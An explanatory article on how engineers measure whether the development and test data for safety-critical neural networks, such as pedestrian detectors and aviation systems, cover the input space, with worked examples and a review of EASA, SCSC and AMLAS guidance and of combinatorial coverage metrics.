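# Input-space coverage of development and test data for neural networks in safety assurance

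## What does it mean to cover a neural network's input space?

Input-space coverage measures how fully a dataset represents the range of inputs a neural network may receive. Engineers measure it for development data, which they use to train and tune the network, and for test data, which they keep out of development and use to produce evidence about the finished network. Coverage matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone. A network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images will eventually receive images of conditions missing from its development and test data, and whoever approves the car needs some idea of how much is missing.

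A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve called the activation function. The last layer gives the output, such as "pedestrian" or a steering angle. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer (usually a label that a person has attached), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that developers therefore influence the result only indirectly, by changing the training data, the input features or the architecture, and mostly do not know what rules the network has learned. They hope for generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs that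 were not in the development data.

In many safety-critical industries, a developer has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim, such as "this emergency brake is acceptably safe on motorways", rests on narrower claims, which are supported by test results, analyses and records. Neural networks fit badly into this scheme. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) argue that AI-based systems break the assumptions of older safety engineering: a human operator who can take over, deterministic behaviour that makes the system testable, a well-defined operating context, and a correct and complete specification before the system enters service. For example, an automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any driver could, and it works on open roads, where nobody can specify the desired behaviour for every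 possible set of conditions. In aviation, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

A safety case needs to define the "stated use" precisely. For automated systems, this definition is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to work, described by parameters such as weather, speed or range. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance with a definition of an ODD adapted from the car industry's standard on driving automation. In EASA's version, an ODD gives the range and distribution of each parameter and accounts for dependencies between parameters. For example, the ODD of a network that recognises runways might allow a distance of five kilometres in clear air but only two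 in haze. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation.

### Coverage in ordinary software

Software testers have long used coverage to decide when to stop testing, because they cannot run a nontrivial program on every possible input. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001), a guide for people who build or approve aircraft software, defines coverage as the extent to which a verification activity has satisfied its objectives. It distinguishes requirements coverage (whether tests exist for each thing the software is supposed to do) from structural coverage (how much of the code those tests executed).

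Structural coverage comes in several strengths. NASA's *SWE-219*, a rule for safety-critical software, includes a line of code that is useful for comparing them. The line activates the emergency brake if the sensor reading exceeds a threshold and the override switch is off.

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. One test that triggers the brake achieves this. Branch coverage, which Hayhurst and colleagues call decision coverage, requires the whole decision to come out true at least once and false at least once, so a tester might add a second test with a low sensor reading. Both tests leave the override off, so they would still pass if the programmer had forgotten to implement it.

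Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes that gap by requiring tests that show each condition can change the outcome by itself. This example needs three tests: high reading with override off (brake), low reading with override off (no brake), and high reading with override on (no brake). The third exposes the forgotten override. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report logical expressions with more than 36 conditions in real airborne code. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests, while testing all of the roughly 69 billion combinations would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. NASA requires 100 percent MC/DC for its safety-critical components.

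Unexecuted code gives a tester quite specific information. If every test passes but some code has never run, *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) gives three possible explanations: the code is right but the requirements are incomplete, the requirements are right but the code does something extra, or both are right but there are too few tests. An engineer can read the code to find out which explanation applies, then fix the problem.

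*Input Space Coverage Matters* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2020) warns that, even in ordinary software, a test suite with full structural coverage can still miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. It recommends measuring coverage of the input space as well. This is much more pressing for neural networks, because structural coverage provides very little evidence for them.

### Why code coverage does not transfer to networks

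Pei and colleagues found that, in most of the deep learning systems they tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100 percent of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

A program that runs a neural network is essentially a set of loops that multiply, add and apply the activation function, layer by layer. The same lines run whether the image shows a child on a crossing or a blank wall. How the network distinguishes the two depends on its weights and the numbers passing through them, which code coverage tools do not measure. Full statement coverage therefore shows only that the tests ran the arithmetic code.

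Full MC/DC coverage of a neural network is either trivial or intractable depending on the activation function, according to *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018). With tanh, the neurons have no branches, so there is nothing to cover. With ReLU, each neuron has a branch because the function returns zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. Full coverage is then intractable for a large network, which has many of these branches, each with an outcome that depends on all the neurons before it.

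Ashmore and Banks name four conditions that make structural coverage informative, and find that neural networks satisfy none of them.

Developers write ordinary safety software from a complete set of requirements. They use neural networks for problems where nobody can write such a set. For example, no engineer has a full, unambiguous and checkable description of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, and if one existed, a programmer could code it directly.

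Engineers break the requirements of ordinary software down step by step until a programmer can turn each piece into code. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) shows where this process stops for a neural network, using a fictional drone that has to detect when it has landed on rough ground. The high-level requirement is easy to write: from acceleration in two directions, height and airspeed, classify the drone as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. In ordinary software, the next level down would contain pseudo-code or formulae. The network has only labelled recordings of landings at that level, so Banks and Ashmore conclude that the training data take the place of the low-level requirements. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification, and a reviewer has to look for it in the data. For example, the reviewer could check whether the data include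 very smooth landings in the wet, which may produce sensor readings much like those of flight.

The third condition is a close link between behaviour and code structure. A reviewer of conventional code can point to the line that releases the brake, but the link between a neuron's activation and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood. The last condition is that testers can measure coverage efficiently, but highly optimised hardware may not give access to individual activations.

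The missing requirements are a more serious objection than the last one, which is a practical problem that a team could often get around by repeating its tests on slower hardware. Without requirements, there is nothing to compare an uncovered item with, and the three-way diagnosis of an unexecuted line has no counterpart. Ashmore and Banks see uses for metrics that count active neurons instead of lines of code, such as comparing training data with independent test data by the neurons each activates, but they do not accept these metrics as a replacement for what structural coverage gives ordinary software.

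An "if" statement divides a program's inputs into those that meet its condition and those that don't, and the programmer wrote it because the difference mattered. In that sense, branch coverage is already a rough form of input coverage, based on divisions written into the program. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* makes this point to justify working on the data. A neural network has no such divisions that a person can read, so testers have to define them themselves.

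### How large the space is

The input space is the set of all inputs the network could be given, whether or not they occur in use. For images it is absurdly large. Take a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, smaller than a typical desktop icon. It has 784 pixels, each with one of 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible pictures is

256⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10¹⁸⁸⁸.

Ten million different images would amount to one part in 10¹⁸⁸¹ of the raw input space. Any coverage figure computed over that space is therefore effectively zero, however much data anyone collects.

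Covering every possible picture would be a poor target anyway. Almost all of them look like television static. Among the rest, a picture and a copy with one pixel a shade darker count as two separate inputs, although no tester would want to spend time on both. A useful measure has to exclude the static and group near-copies together.

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, make a start on this by separating four spaces:

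- The input space contains everything the model can accept. Their example is any 256 by 256 grid of brightness values, static included.
- The operational space contains the inputs to expect when the system works in its intended surroundings. An image with a fly on the camera lens belongs here.
- The failure space contains the inputs that arrive when some other part of the system has broken. An image through a cracked lens belongs here.
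- The adversarial space contains the inputs that arrive when somebody attacks the system, for example a road sign with small alterations, chosen so that the network misreads it.

The fly and the crack may spoil an image in much the same way, but they have different origins, so engineers need to look for examples in different places. Flies come from the environment, so a team can find them by collecting data in the field. For failures, Ashmore and colleagues recommend examining the system architecture to identify which faults could reach the network. If a camera that fails its built-in test never passes on an image, for example, that fault needs no data. Many of the remaining faults are too expensive or dangerous to produce physically, so the team has to synthesise examples. For attacks, the team can try known methods, but this doesn't cover unknown ones.

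The operational space is expected to be a surface within the input space, with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Moving along this surface corresponds to changes such as a pedestrian coming closer or the light fading, while stepping off it in a random direction produces noise. Nobody has an equation for the surface, and Ashmore and colleagues list measuring completeness over the operational space as an open challenge.

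The operational space also differs from the ODD. An ODD contains descriptions, such as "rain, at night, 80 km/h", and a single description corresponds to a vast number of the pixel grids that make up the operational space.

### What a coverage metric consists of

Every coverage metric consists of a space, a division of that space into items, and a rule for when the data cover an item. Its value is the number of covered items divided by the total number of items. In branch coverage, for example, the space is the code, the items are the possible outcomes of each decision, and a test set covers an outcome if it produces that outcome at least once.

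For a network, the engineers have to choose all three, and their choices greatly affect the coverage figure. Suppose a team describes the ODD of a pedestrian detector by weather (clear, rain or fog) and light (day or night), which gives six combinations. The team has two candidate data sets of 600 images each. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Expected share in use | Images in set A | Images in set B |
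|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 60% | 360 | 100 |
| Clear, night | 20% | 120 | 100 |
| Rain, day | 10% | 60 | 100 |
| Rain, night | 5% | 30 | 100 |
| Fog, day | 4% | 30 | 100 |
| Fog, night | 1% | 0 | 100 |

If the items are the six combinations and one image is enough to cover an item, set A covers five of the six, or 83 percent. If the items are the five single values (clear, rain, fog, day, night), coverage rises to 100 percent, because the set includes daytime images of fog and clear-weather images of night. If the items are the six combinations but each needs at least 50 images, coverage drops to 50 percent. The images are the same in all three cases, so a coverage figure is close to meaningless without its items and its rule.

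The chosen space can also omit relevant conditions. Neither weather nor light has a value for smoke, so an image of a road near a wildfire is counted as "fog" or "clear", and the coverage figure does not change. EASA calls such an input a "novelty", meaning that it lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside if the ODD had at least one more parameter to describe it, so calculations on the existing parameters cannot detect it.

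### Completeness and representativeness

The same table shows the difference between completeness and representativeness, which people often confuse. A dataset is complete if every relevant condition or combination of conditions appears in it, and representative if conditions appear in the proportions expected in use. Set A has no foggy nights, so it is incomplete, though it is close to representative. Set B is complete but far from representative, because foggy nights make up a sixth of its images and a hundredth of real use.

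Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in every image of a foggy night and makes no other mistakes. It scores perfectly on set A but fails on 100 of the 600 images in set B, about 17 percent, so the team finds the fault at once. But 17 percent overestimates the network's failure rate on the road, which is 1 percent. The team can recover the true rate from set B only if it knows each condition's expected share and weights the results by those shares.

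Set B is balanced because every condition has the same number of images. Ashmore and colleagues treat balance as an internal property of a data set, which one can check by counting, without knowing anything about the world the system will work in. Checking representativeness requires that outside knowledge, and so does checking completeness, since somebody has to decide which conditions are relevant. EASA's definition also requires the data to cover the ODD "sufficiently", and the developer has to define what that means in its own data quality requirements.

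A data set can be both complete and representative. With 600 images in exactly the expected proportions, the team would have six images of foggy nights, and the set would be complete if one image per condition is enough. But six images are very few for training and few for testing. To get 100 images of foggy nights in the same proportions, the team would need 10,000 images, 6,000 of them taken on clear days.

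## What must development data cover, and what must test data cover?

Whether six images of foggy nights are enough depends on whether the team uses them as development data, to train the network to handle foggy nights correctly, or as test data, to check whether the finished network does.

Banks and Ashmore's argument implies that a gap in the development data is a missing requirement. If those data contain no foggy nights, nobody has specified what the network should do on one. The network will still produce an output, as it does for any image of the right size. That output may be correct if what the network learned from daytime fog and clear nights happens to carry over.

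A gap in the test data leaves part of the safety case untested. Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the emergency brake works throughout its ODD. If the ODD includes foggy nights but the test data do not, no test result supports the claim for foggy nights, though the network may handle them perfectly well.

The two kinds of gap also need different repairs. A team can fill a gap in the test data by collecting the missing images and running the network on them, and its earlier results remain valid. Filling a gap in the development data requires retraining the network, which can change any of its weights. The earlier results from clear days apply only to the old network, so the team has to repeat those tests as well.

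Often the same condition is missing from both sets. If a team collects all its images on one summer's drives and splits them at random, neither set contains snow. The development data then don't specify how the network should behave in snow, and no test reveals the omission. The test score will probably be high, because every test image closely resembles some of the training images.

Several organisations have published guidance on what each kind of data should contain. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of engineers, researchers and regulators, publishes *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, or SCSC-153 for short. Its third edition, SCSC (2022), lists objectives with examples of how to meet them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a six-stage process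 for building a safety case around a machine learning component. In aviation, the main text is the concept paper that EASA issued in 2024. Unfortunately, the three use the same words for different things:

| Use of the data | SCSC | Hawkins and colleagues | EASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the weights | training data | development data | training data |
| Developers' own checks on candidate networks | test data | development data, then internal test data | validation data |
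| Evidence about the finished network | verification data | verification data | test data |

Only the last row corresponds to test data in the sense of data kept out of development, although SCSC allows this verification data to overlap with the developers' datasets. EASA does not allow that overlap.

### What development data have to contain

SCSC's objective COM1-3 is that "data captures the required algorithm behaviour". It belongs to the "experience" projection, a group of objectives about training data. SCSC points out that these data contain the requirements only implicitly, as pairs of inputs and desired outputs, so nobody can review the requirements directly. The developer therefore has to argue that this data set suits this behaviour.

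SCSC suggests that developers start with exploratory analysis by plotting the distribution of each feature, looking for correlations between pairs of features, and picking out typical and unusual samples. They can then discuss the results with domain experts. For a pedestrian detector, the plots might show that every child in the data appears near a school in daylight. A road safety expert would quickly notice that the data includes no children at dusk, so it doesn't specify how the detector should handle them.

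Hawkins and colleagues ask for written data requirements under four headings, and give examples of each:

- Relevance is how closely the data match the intended use. For a car, the camera should sit where it will sit on the real vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road.
- Completeness, in their example, means samples at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlights on rural roads and under urban street lighting.
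- Accuracy concerns the labels. If the network has to place a pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position, the labellers need to know which part of the body counts. One possible rule is the part closest to the roadway.
- Balance also applies to the people in the data. A model for detecting acute kidney failure learned from data in which 93.6 percent of the patients were male, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

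A coverage metric cannot detect an accuracy problem. If labellers overlooked the pedestrian in a thousand images of foggy nights, those images still count towards coverage of foggy nights, but they specify the wrong behaviour.

Development data may also go beyond the ODD. SCSC suggests that training a network for recognising British traffic signs on signs from continental Europe and elsewhere could make it more robust. Developers may enrich the data by raising the share of rare but important cases above their share in real use, for example with synthetic images. A mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use is therefore not necessarily a fault.

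Enriching the training set fits a little awkwardly with EASA's objectives, as described by Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Under objective DA-04, the developer writes quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including their completeness and representativeness. Under DM-07, the developer checks the data against those requirements. Data count as representative if they follow the distribution prescribed for the input space, so an enriched training set would fail the check if that distribution matched the proportions expected in use. But developers write the requirements themselves, so they can presumably prescribe the enriched proportions for the training set and explain why.

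Many teams use their own images to adapt a network that someone else has already trained on a large general collection of images. Their development data then include that collection, which they may never have seen. SCSC expects the safety argument to discuss the original network, including the possibility that it has a backdoor or other unwanted behaviour. A coverage figure for the team's own images does not account for that collection or for any behaviour inherited from the original network.

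### Behaviour coverage and experience coverage

Tests must cover both the network's behaviour and the conditions in which it operates. Behaviour coverage is how fully the tests exercise the network's required behaviour and its actual behaviour, in its outputs and internal activity. Experience coverage is how fully they exercise the range of conditions in the development data, and conditions of use missing from that data.

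A dataset can have high coverage of one kind and almost none of the other. If a tester photographed empty roads in every combination of weather and light, experience coverage would be complete on those parameters, but the data would contain no pedestrians for the detector to find. Another tester could photograph pedestrians at every distance and in every position, but all on the same sunny afternoon.

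SCSC makes a similar distinction in objective COM2-5, which calls for verification "with an appropriate level of coverage". SCSC expects coverage measures to account for both the input domain and the algorithm's internal features. Coverage of the input domain corresponds fairly well to experience coverage. Coverage of internal features is only part of behaviour coverage, which also includes the required responses.

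Hawkins and colleagues show how a requirement on a car translates into a required response from its network. The car has to identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. For the network, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Testers need pedestrians of various shapes and sizes, because a network that draws accurate boxes around standing adults may not do so around crouching children. EASA's objective LM-10 also requires developers to analyse whether their test cases cover all the requirements.

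Testers also need cases in which the correct response is to do nothing. SCSC recommends three groups of images for testing a pedestrian detector: images that should count as containing pedestrians, images that might, and images that definitely should not. Images in the last group are easy to produce and often make effective tests. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would pass every test in the first group, but a car that relied on it would brake constantly.

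Testers can measure coverage of the network's internal activity by recording which neurons each test activates. SCSC considers combinations of neurons more promising than single neurons. It also warns against relying only on a network's internal features, because they depend on the training data. A network developed without examples of fog may have no internal feature for it. Its neurons might respond to a foggy road much as they respond to an empty one, and a coverage measure based on those neurons would show no gap. Testers therefore also need a description of the conditions that does not come from the network.

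Development data are never complete, so experience coverage includes conditions that they lack. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and the inputs in development, and SCSC's objective COM1-4 is to protect against its adverse effects. Most of that protection has to work in service, for example by detecting unfamiliar inputs and slowing the car, but tests can show beforehand how the network behaves on such inputs. Where named conditions describe the inputs, a tester can find candidates for these tests by listing the combinations of conditions that occur in use but not in the development data.

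A statistical comparison of the two sets of inputs can miss a difference that matters or find one that doesn't. SCSC gives the example of values spread symmetrically around zero, where flipping every sign reverses their meaning but leaves the statistics unchanged. A wiring fault that swapped left and right in a steering signal could have this effect. In some cases, statistical tests have found differences between training and test data that had no noticeable effect on performance.

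EASA divides experience coverage among several objectives. Under LM-12, developers check the network's stability across the whole ODD, in normal, edge and corner cases, by applying small disturbances such as sensor noise. LM-13 adds adverse conditions within the ODD, such as snow and fog for a camera. It also adds out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs, which testers choose because they may disrupt the network even though they are not in the requirements. Some of these tests fall outside the ODD, so a coverage figure computed over the ODD does not include them.

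### One detector and three data sets

A pedestrian detector needs at least three sets of images: an enriched training set, a test set that matches the proportions found in operation, and a separate stress set. The numbers below are invented, and each image contains one pedestrian. The last column gives the share of pedestrians that the finished network misses in new images of each kind.

| Scene | Share in use | Training set | Test set | Stress set | Missed in new images |
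|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 50,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Night, street lights | 9% | 25,000 | 900 | 0 | 1% |
| Night, unlit road | 1% | 25,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 20% |

The team enriched the training set because training reduces the average error over all the images. If the set had kept the proportions found in operation, a network could miss every pedestrian on an unlit road and still be right 99 percent of the time, so learning those scenes would reduce the average error only slightly.

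The test set is there to estimate how often the detector will fail on the road. The true rate is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.38%,

and the test set should come close to it, with about 38 misses in 10,000 images. New images in the proportions of the training set would give

0.50 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.25 × 20% = 5.3%,

which is 14 times too high. Weighting the results by share in use would correct this, as with the foggy nights, but it could not correct a test on the training images themselves. The algorithm has already fitted the network to those images, so the network will probably do better on them than on new ones.

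The test set is poor at revealing rare weaknesses. Suppose one unlit scene in a hundred has a pedestrian in dark clothing in front of oncoming headlights, and the network misses half of these pedestrians. The combination makes up 0.01 percent of use, so the test set contains one such image on average and has a more than one in three chance of containing none. Even if the network fails on such an image, a single miss among 38 is unlikely to attract attention.

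The stress set has 500 images of this combination, and the network misses the pedestrian in about 250 of them, which makes the weakness obvious. But the stress set cannot replace the test set. If the network misses 700 of the 2,000 pedestrians in the stress set, that 35 percent miss rate depends on which hard cases the engineers thought of and how many of each they collected. Weighting the cases won't help unless someone knows how common each one is in use. Pooling the two sets would give 738 misses in 12,000 images, but that rate of about 6 percent would measure neither how often the network misses pedestrians on the road nor how often it misses them in this combination.

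Hawkins and colleagues explain that a set that represents normal operation tends to lack such cases because difficult conditions rarely coincide. Their example is a car with its headlights on high beam, in fog, on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This combination lies within the operating domain but is unlikely to appear in the development data. They recommend that verification data focus on such challenging conditions and that the people who collect the data try to test the network "to breaking point".

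All three sets also need images without pedestrians, including at night. If the team enriches the data with night images that all show pedestrians, and nearly all its images of empty roads are sunny, the network can learn to treat darkness as a sign of a pedestrian. It will then do well on the night images in the table but brake on real roads at night when no pedestrian is there.

### Keeping the sets apart

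In the example, the engineers find that the detector misses people in front of headlights. If they add the 500 stress images to the training set and retrain, the new network may find the pedestrian in all 500, but the engineers can't tell from this whether it handles headlights in general or has only fitted those images. Hawkins and colleagues recommend hiding verification data from the developers for this reason, because training can always produce a model that avoids the failure on a particular sample without making it robust to the wider class of failure. Machine learning engineers call it data leakage when information from test data reaches the development process.

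The team can still use the 500 images for training, as long as it collects new images of headlights for the next test. EASA warns that correcting the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the developer needs a new, independent one. A team that expects several rounds of testing has to budget for several test sets, and images of the rare conditions that make a stress set useful are expensive to collect.

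For safety-related applications, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the training and validation sets. This condition is weak for video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are different data points but show nearly the same scene. If a team assigns frames at random, most test frames will have a near-copy in the training set, and the test will mainly measure memorization. Splitting the data by whole journeys avoids this problem, and splitting by city or season is stricter.

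SCSC sees a benefit in measuring at least part of the performance on an entirely independent data set, despite the cost, because this protects against shortcut learning. A network learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is unlikely to do so in use. For example, one test car with a scratched lens might have taken all the night images of pedestrians. The scratch would then predict a pedestrian in the training set and in any test set split from the same recordings, but a test set recorded with a second car would reveal that the network was relying on the scratch.

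Independence can also apply to people. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of independence to be proportionate to how critical the network is, ranging from data from different sources, such as different hospitals for a medical system, to separate engineers, teams or organisations. They also require a log of the measures that kept verification data away from the developers. Developers and testers have to work from the same ODD, so the developers know which conditions the tests should cover, but they must not know which images the testers chose.

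Independence does not improve coverage by itself. Two teams that never exchange an image can both collect their data in summer.

According to EASA, the test set should ideally consist of real data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models (networks that stand in for another model), whose test sets may consist entirely of output from a high-fidelity model.

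### Collecting tests that find faults

A stress set depends on someone thinking of the right hard cases. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a more systematic way to find them. They borrow from defect-based software testing, in which testers list known kinds of mistake, such as division by zero, and design test cases to provoke each one. They call a test set "good" if it contains problematic inputs that uncover defects, and "adequate" if it uncovers defects from every class that the engineers have identified as safety-critical.

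Their procedure starts from an existing test set and has four steps:

1. Choose a metric of data quality and identify the class of defect it addresses. A scenario coverage metric, for example, addresses combinations of conditions that the data lack.
2. Measure the metric on the test set. If it falls short of its target, collect or generate new data.
3. Run the network on the new data and measure its performance, for example by the share of objects it misses. If performance drops, the new data are exposing defects. A threshold on this measure filters out data that don't expose any.
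4. Choose another metric, aimed at a different class of defect, and repeat.

Sahu and Carlan demonstrate this with an open-source toolbox that measures scenario coverage, sensitivity to noise and patterns of neuron activation. The scenario metric can identify which new combination would raise coverage most, but it doesn't account for how realistic the combination is. One of their examples is sunshine with snow and a rainbow. An engineer therefore has to judge how likely each combination is in real life and how hard it would be to obtain. For inputs that no test covers, they add a monitor that blocks the network's output on unfamiliar data in service.

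Sahu and Carlan tried the procedure on a network that recognises stop signs and on one that marks the pixels of railway track in an image. The initial test data for the first came from a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, and for the second from a collection of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams. Both networks performed worse on the enhanced test sets than on the initial ones. Sahu and Carlan conclude that the additions contain critical cases missing from the initial sets.

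That conclusion is reasonable, but the drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the third step selects data that cause a drop. The drop shows that the procedure can find harder inputs, but it takes a separate argument to establish whether those inputs matter for safety or whether the list of defect classes is complete. Sahu and Carlan leave the choice of metrics open and note that, in practice, developers use the metrics they have tools or expertise for.

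The filter can also remove evidence of coverage. If the network handles the first 50 images of snow at night correctly, those images reveal no defect and the filter may discard them, but a safety case needs them as evidence that the network works in snow at night. A team should therefore record such passes before it filters, and keep the filtered data as a stress set, separate from the set it uses to estimate a failure rate. The filtered data also reflect the weaknesses of one network, so the team has to repeat the search after retraining.

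### What the guidance leaves to the developer

None of this guidance specifies how much coverage is enough. SCSC deliberately uses words like "appropriate" and "suitable" instead of a number so that the guidance applies in many industries, and it expects users to justify their interpretation. The third edition describes its objectives as not yet "proven through use". The fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), has the same stated aim and scope and repeats the explanation of "appropriate".

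Hawkins and colleagues require the data to cover all the stated dimensions of variation "sufficiently". They illustrate the difficulty with a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven types of weather and at eight levels of occlusion. That gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations,

and a systematic check might find, for example, no 40 mph sign in light rain, half hidden, early in the morning. They accept that most practical systems cannot have complete data. The developer has to identify the gaps and explain why they do not undermine the safety case. They set no maximum number of gaps and no minimum number of images per combination. Their guidance dates from February 2021, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page still offers the methodology, with examples of its use in wildfire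 detection, emergency braking and the treatment of sepsis.

EASA's objectives are the most detailed. Under DM-08, the developer confirms that the test data cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness and representativeness. LM-16 concerns the completeness of verification, and Stefani and colleagues read it as anticipating coverage of every pair of ODD parameters. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) adds that EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small hypercubes and checking the data density in each. But Stefani and colleagues found in August 2026 that existing guidance still does not specify how to quantify completeness or representativeness, or which metrics are adequate. EASA's own research project on machine learning approval proposes a grid for choosing among methods.

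These objectives are not yet binding. EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation. In September, EASA's summary for aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) listed representativeness among the matters that need controls, again without a figure. A separate industry standard, ED-324, was still in development in June 2026 and targeted for December, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

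Carmakers are in a similar position. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without any component breaking, requires data sets that approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan find that it gives no practical guidance on collecting them. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles published in December 2024, treats data sets as engineering products with their own requirements, verification and maintenance, but it also leaves the coverage targets to the developer.

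Stefani and colleagues offer a procedure for meeting EASA's two demands in one data set. The developer first adds data until each parameter follows its target distribution, then checks the combinations of parameters. They argue that the reverse order would fail because adding data to correct the distribution changes the mix of combinations and invalidates the earlier check. This is only partly right, because if one example is enough to cover a combination, adding data cannot undo that coverage. Adding rare combinations does disturb the distribution, however, and the developer then has to add many more common cases to restore the proportions. This is practical for Stefani and colleagues, who simulate aircraft encounters, but much less so for a team that has to photograph every scene.

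## How is coverage counted when inputs are described by named conditions?

Before an engineer can check combinations of parameters, a person or a program must label every input with one value per parameter, such as "fog" for weather. The engineer then measures coverage by counting the labels.

### Pairs, triples and full combinations

The basic measure is t-way coverage. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, 2013) describes measures of this kind for software tests not designed to cover combinations. Such tests can still be measured because any set of tests covers some combinations.

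A t-way combination specifies values for *t* of the parameters and leaves the rest open. "Fog at night" is a two-way combination, or pair, and "fog at night on a motorway" is a three-way combination, or triple. The t-way coverage of a data set is

t-way coverage = (t-way combinations that appear in the data) ÷ (all valid t-way combinations).

A combination is valid if it can occur. For example, a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, so that pair does not count.

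Suppose a team describes its images by weather (clear, rain or fog), time (day or night) and road (motorway, country road or city street). There are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 full combinations. Weather and time give 3 × 2 = 6 pairs, weather and road give 3 × 3 = 9, and time and road give 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 21. Each image contains three pairs, and nine images can cover all 21. Each cell below stands for one image and gives its time of day.

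| | Motorway | Country road | City street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | day | night | day |
| Rain | night | day | night |
| Fog | day | night | day |

Every cell has an image, so every kind of weather appears with every kind of road. Every row and every column contains both day and night, so both times of day appear with every kind of weather and every kind of road. Two-way coverage is therefore 100 percent, but three-way coverage is only 9 out of 18, or 50 percent. One of the missing triples is a country road at night in the rain. The images include each pair of these conditions, but a network that fails only when all three occur together would pass a test on these images.

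Testers accept this weakness because of how the numbers grow. Each new parameter multiplies the number of full combinations, but only adds to the number of pairs. With 20 parameters of five values each, there are

5²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹³ full combinations, but only 190 × 25 = 4,750 pairs,

because there are 190 ways to choose two parameters out of 20 and 25 pairs of values for each choice. There are 142,500 triples. A single image covers 190 of the pairs at once.

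Whether covering pairs is enough depends on how many conditions must coincide for the network to fail. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures in ordinary software. There is less evidence for neural networks. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) quotes two descriptions of driving failures. In the first, a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky, a combination of two factors. In the second, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun, a combination of three. Stefani and colleagues think EASA anticipates pairwise coverage, which would require a test of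 the first combination but not the second. Two examples are too few to establish how often failures need four or more conditions.

T-way coverage can be high even when gaps are spread over many parameters. Simos, Kleine and colleagues define a stricter version in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, which counts a group of parameters only if the data contain every valid combination of their values. If the team loses its image of a clear day on a motorway, ordinary pair coverage falls to 20 out of 21, or 95 percent. The stricter version falls to 67 percent, because one of the three pairs of parameters is now missing a combination.

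### Choosing which scenario to add

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka developed a method for deciding which image to collect next once an engineer has a list of missing pairs, in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*. Their measure, k-projection coverage, counts combinations of *k* parameters as t-way coverage does, but it also lets experts ask for more images of important conditions.

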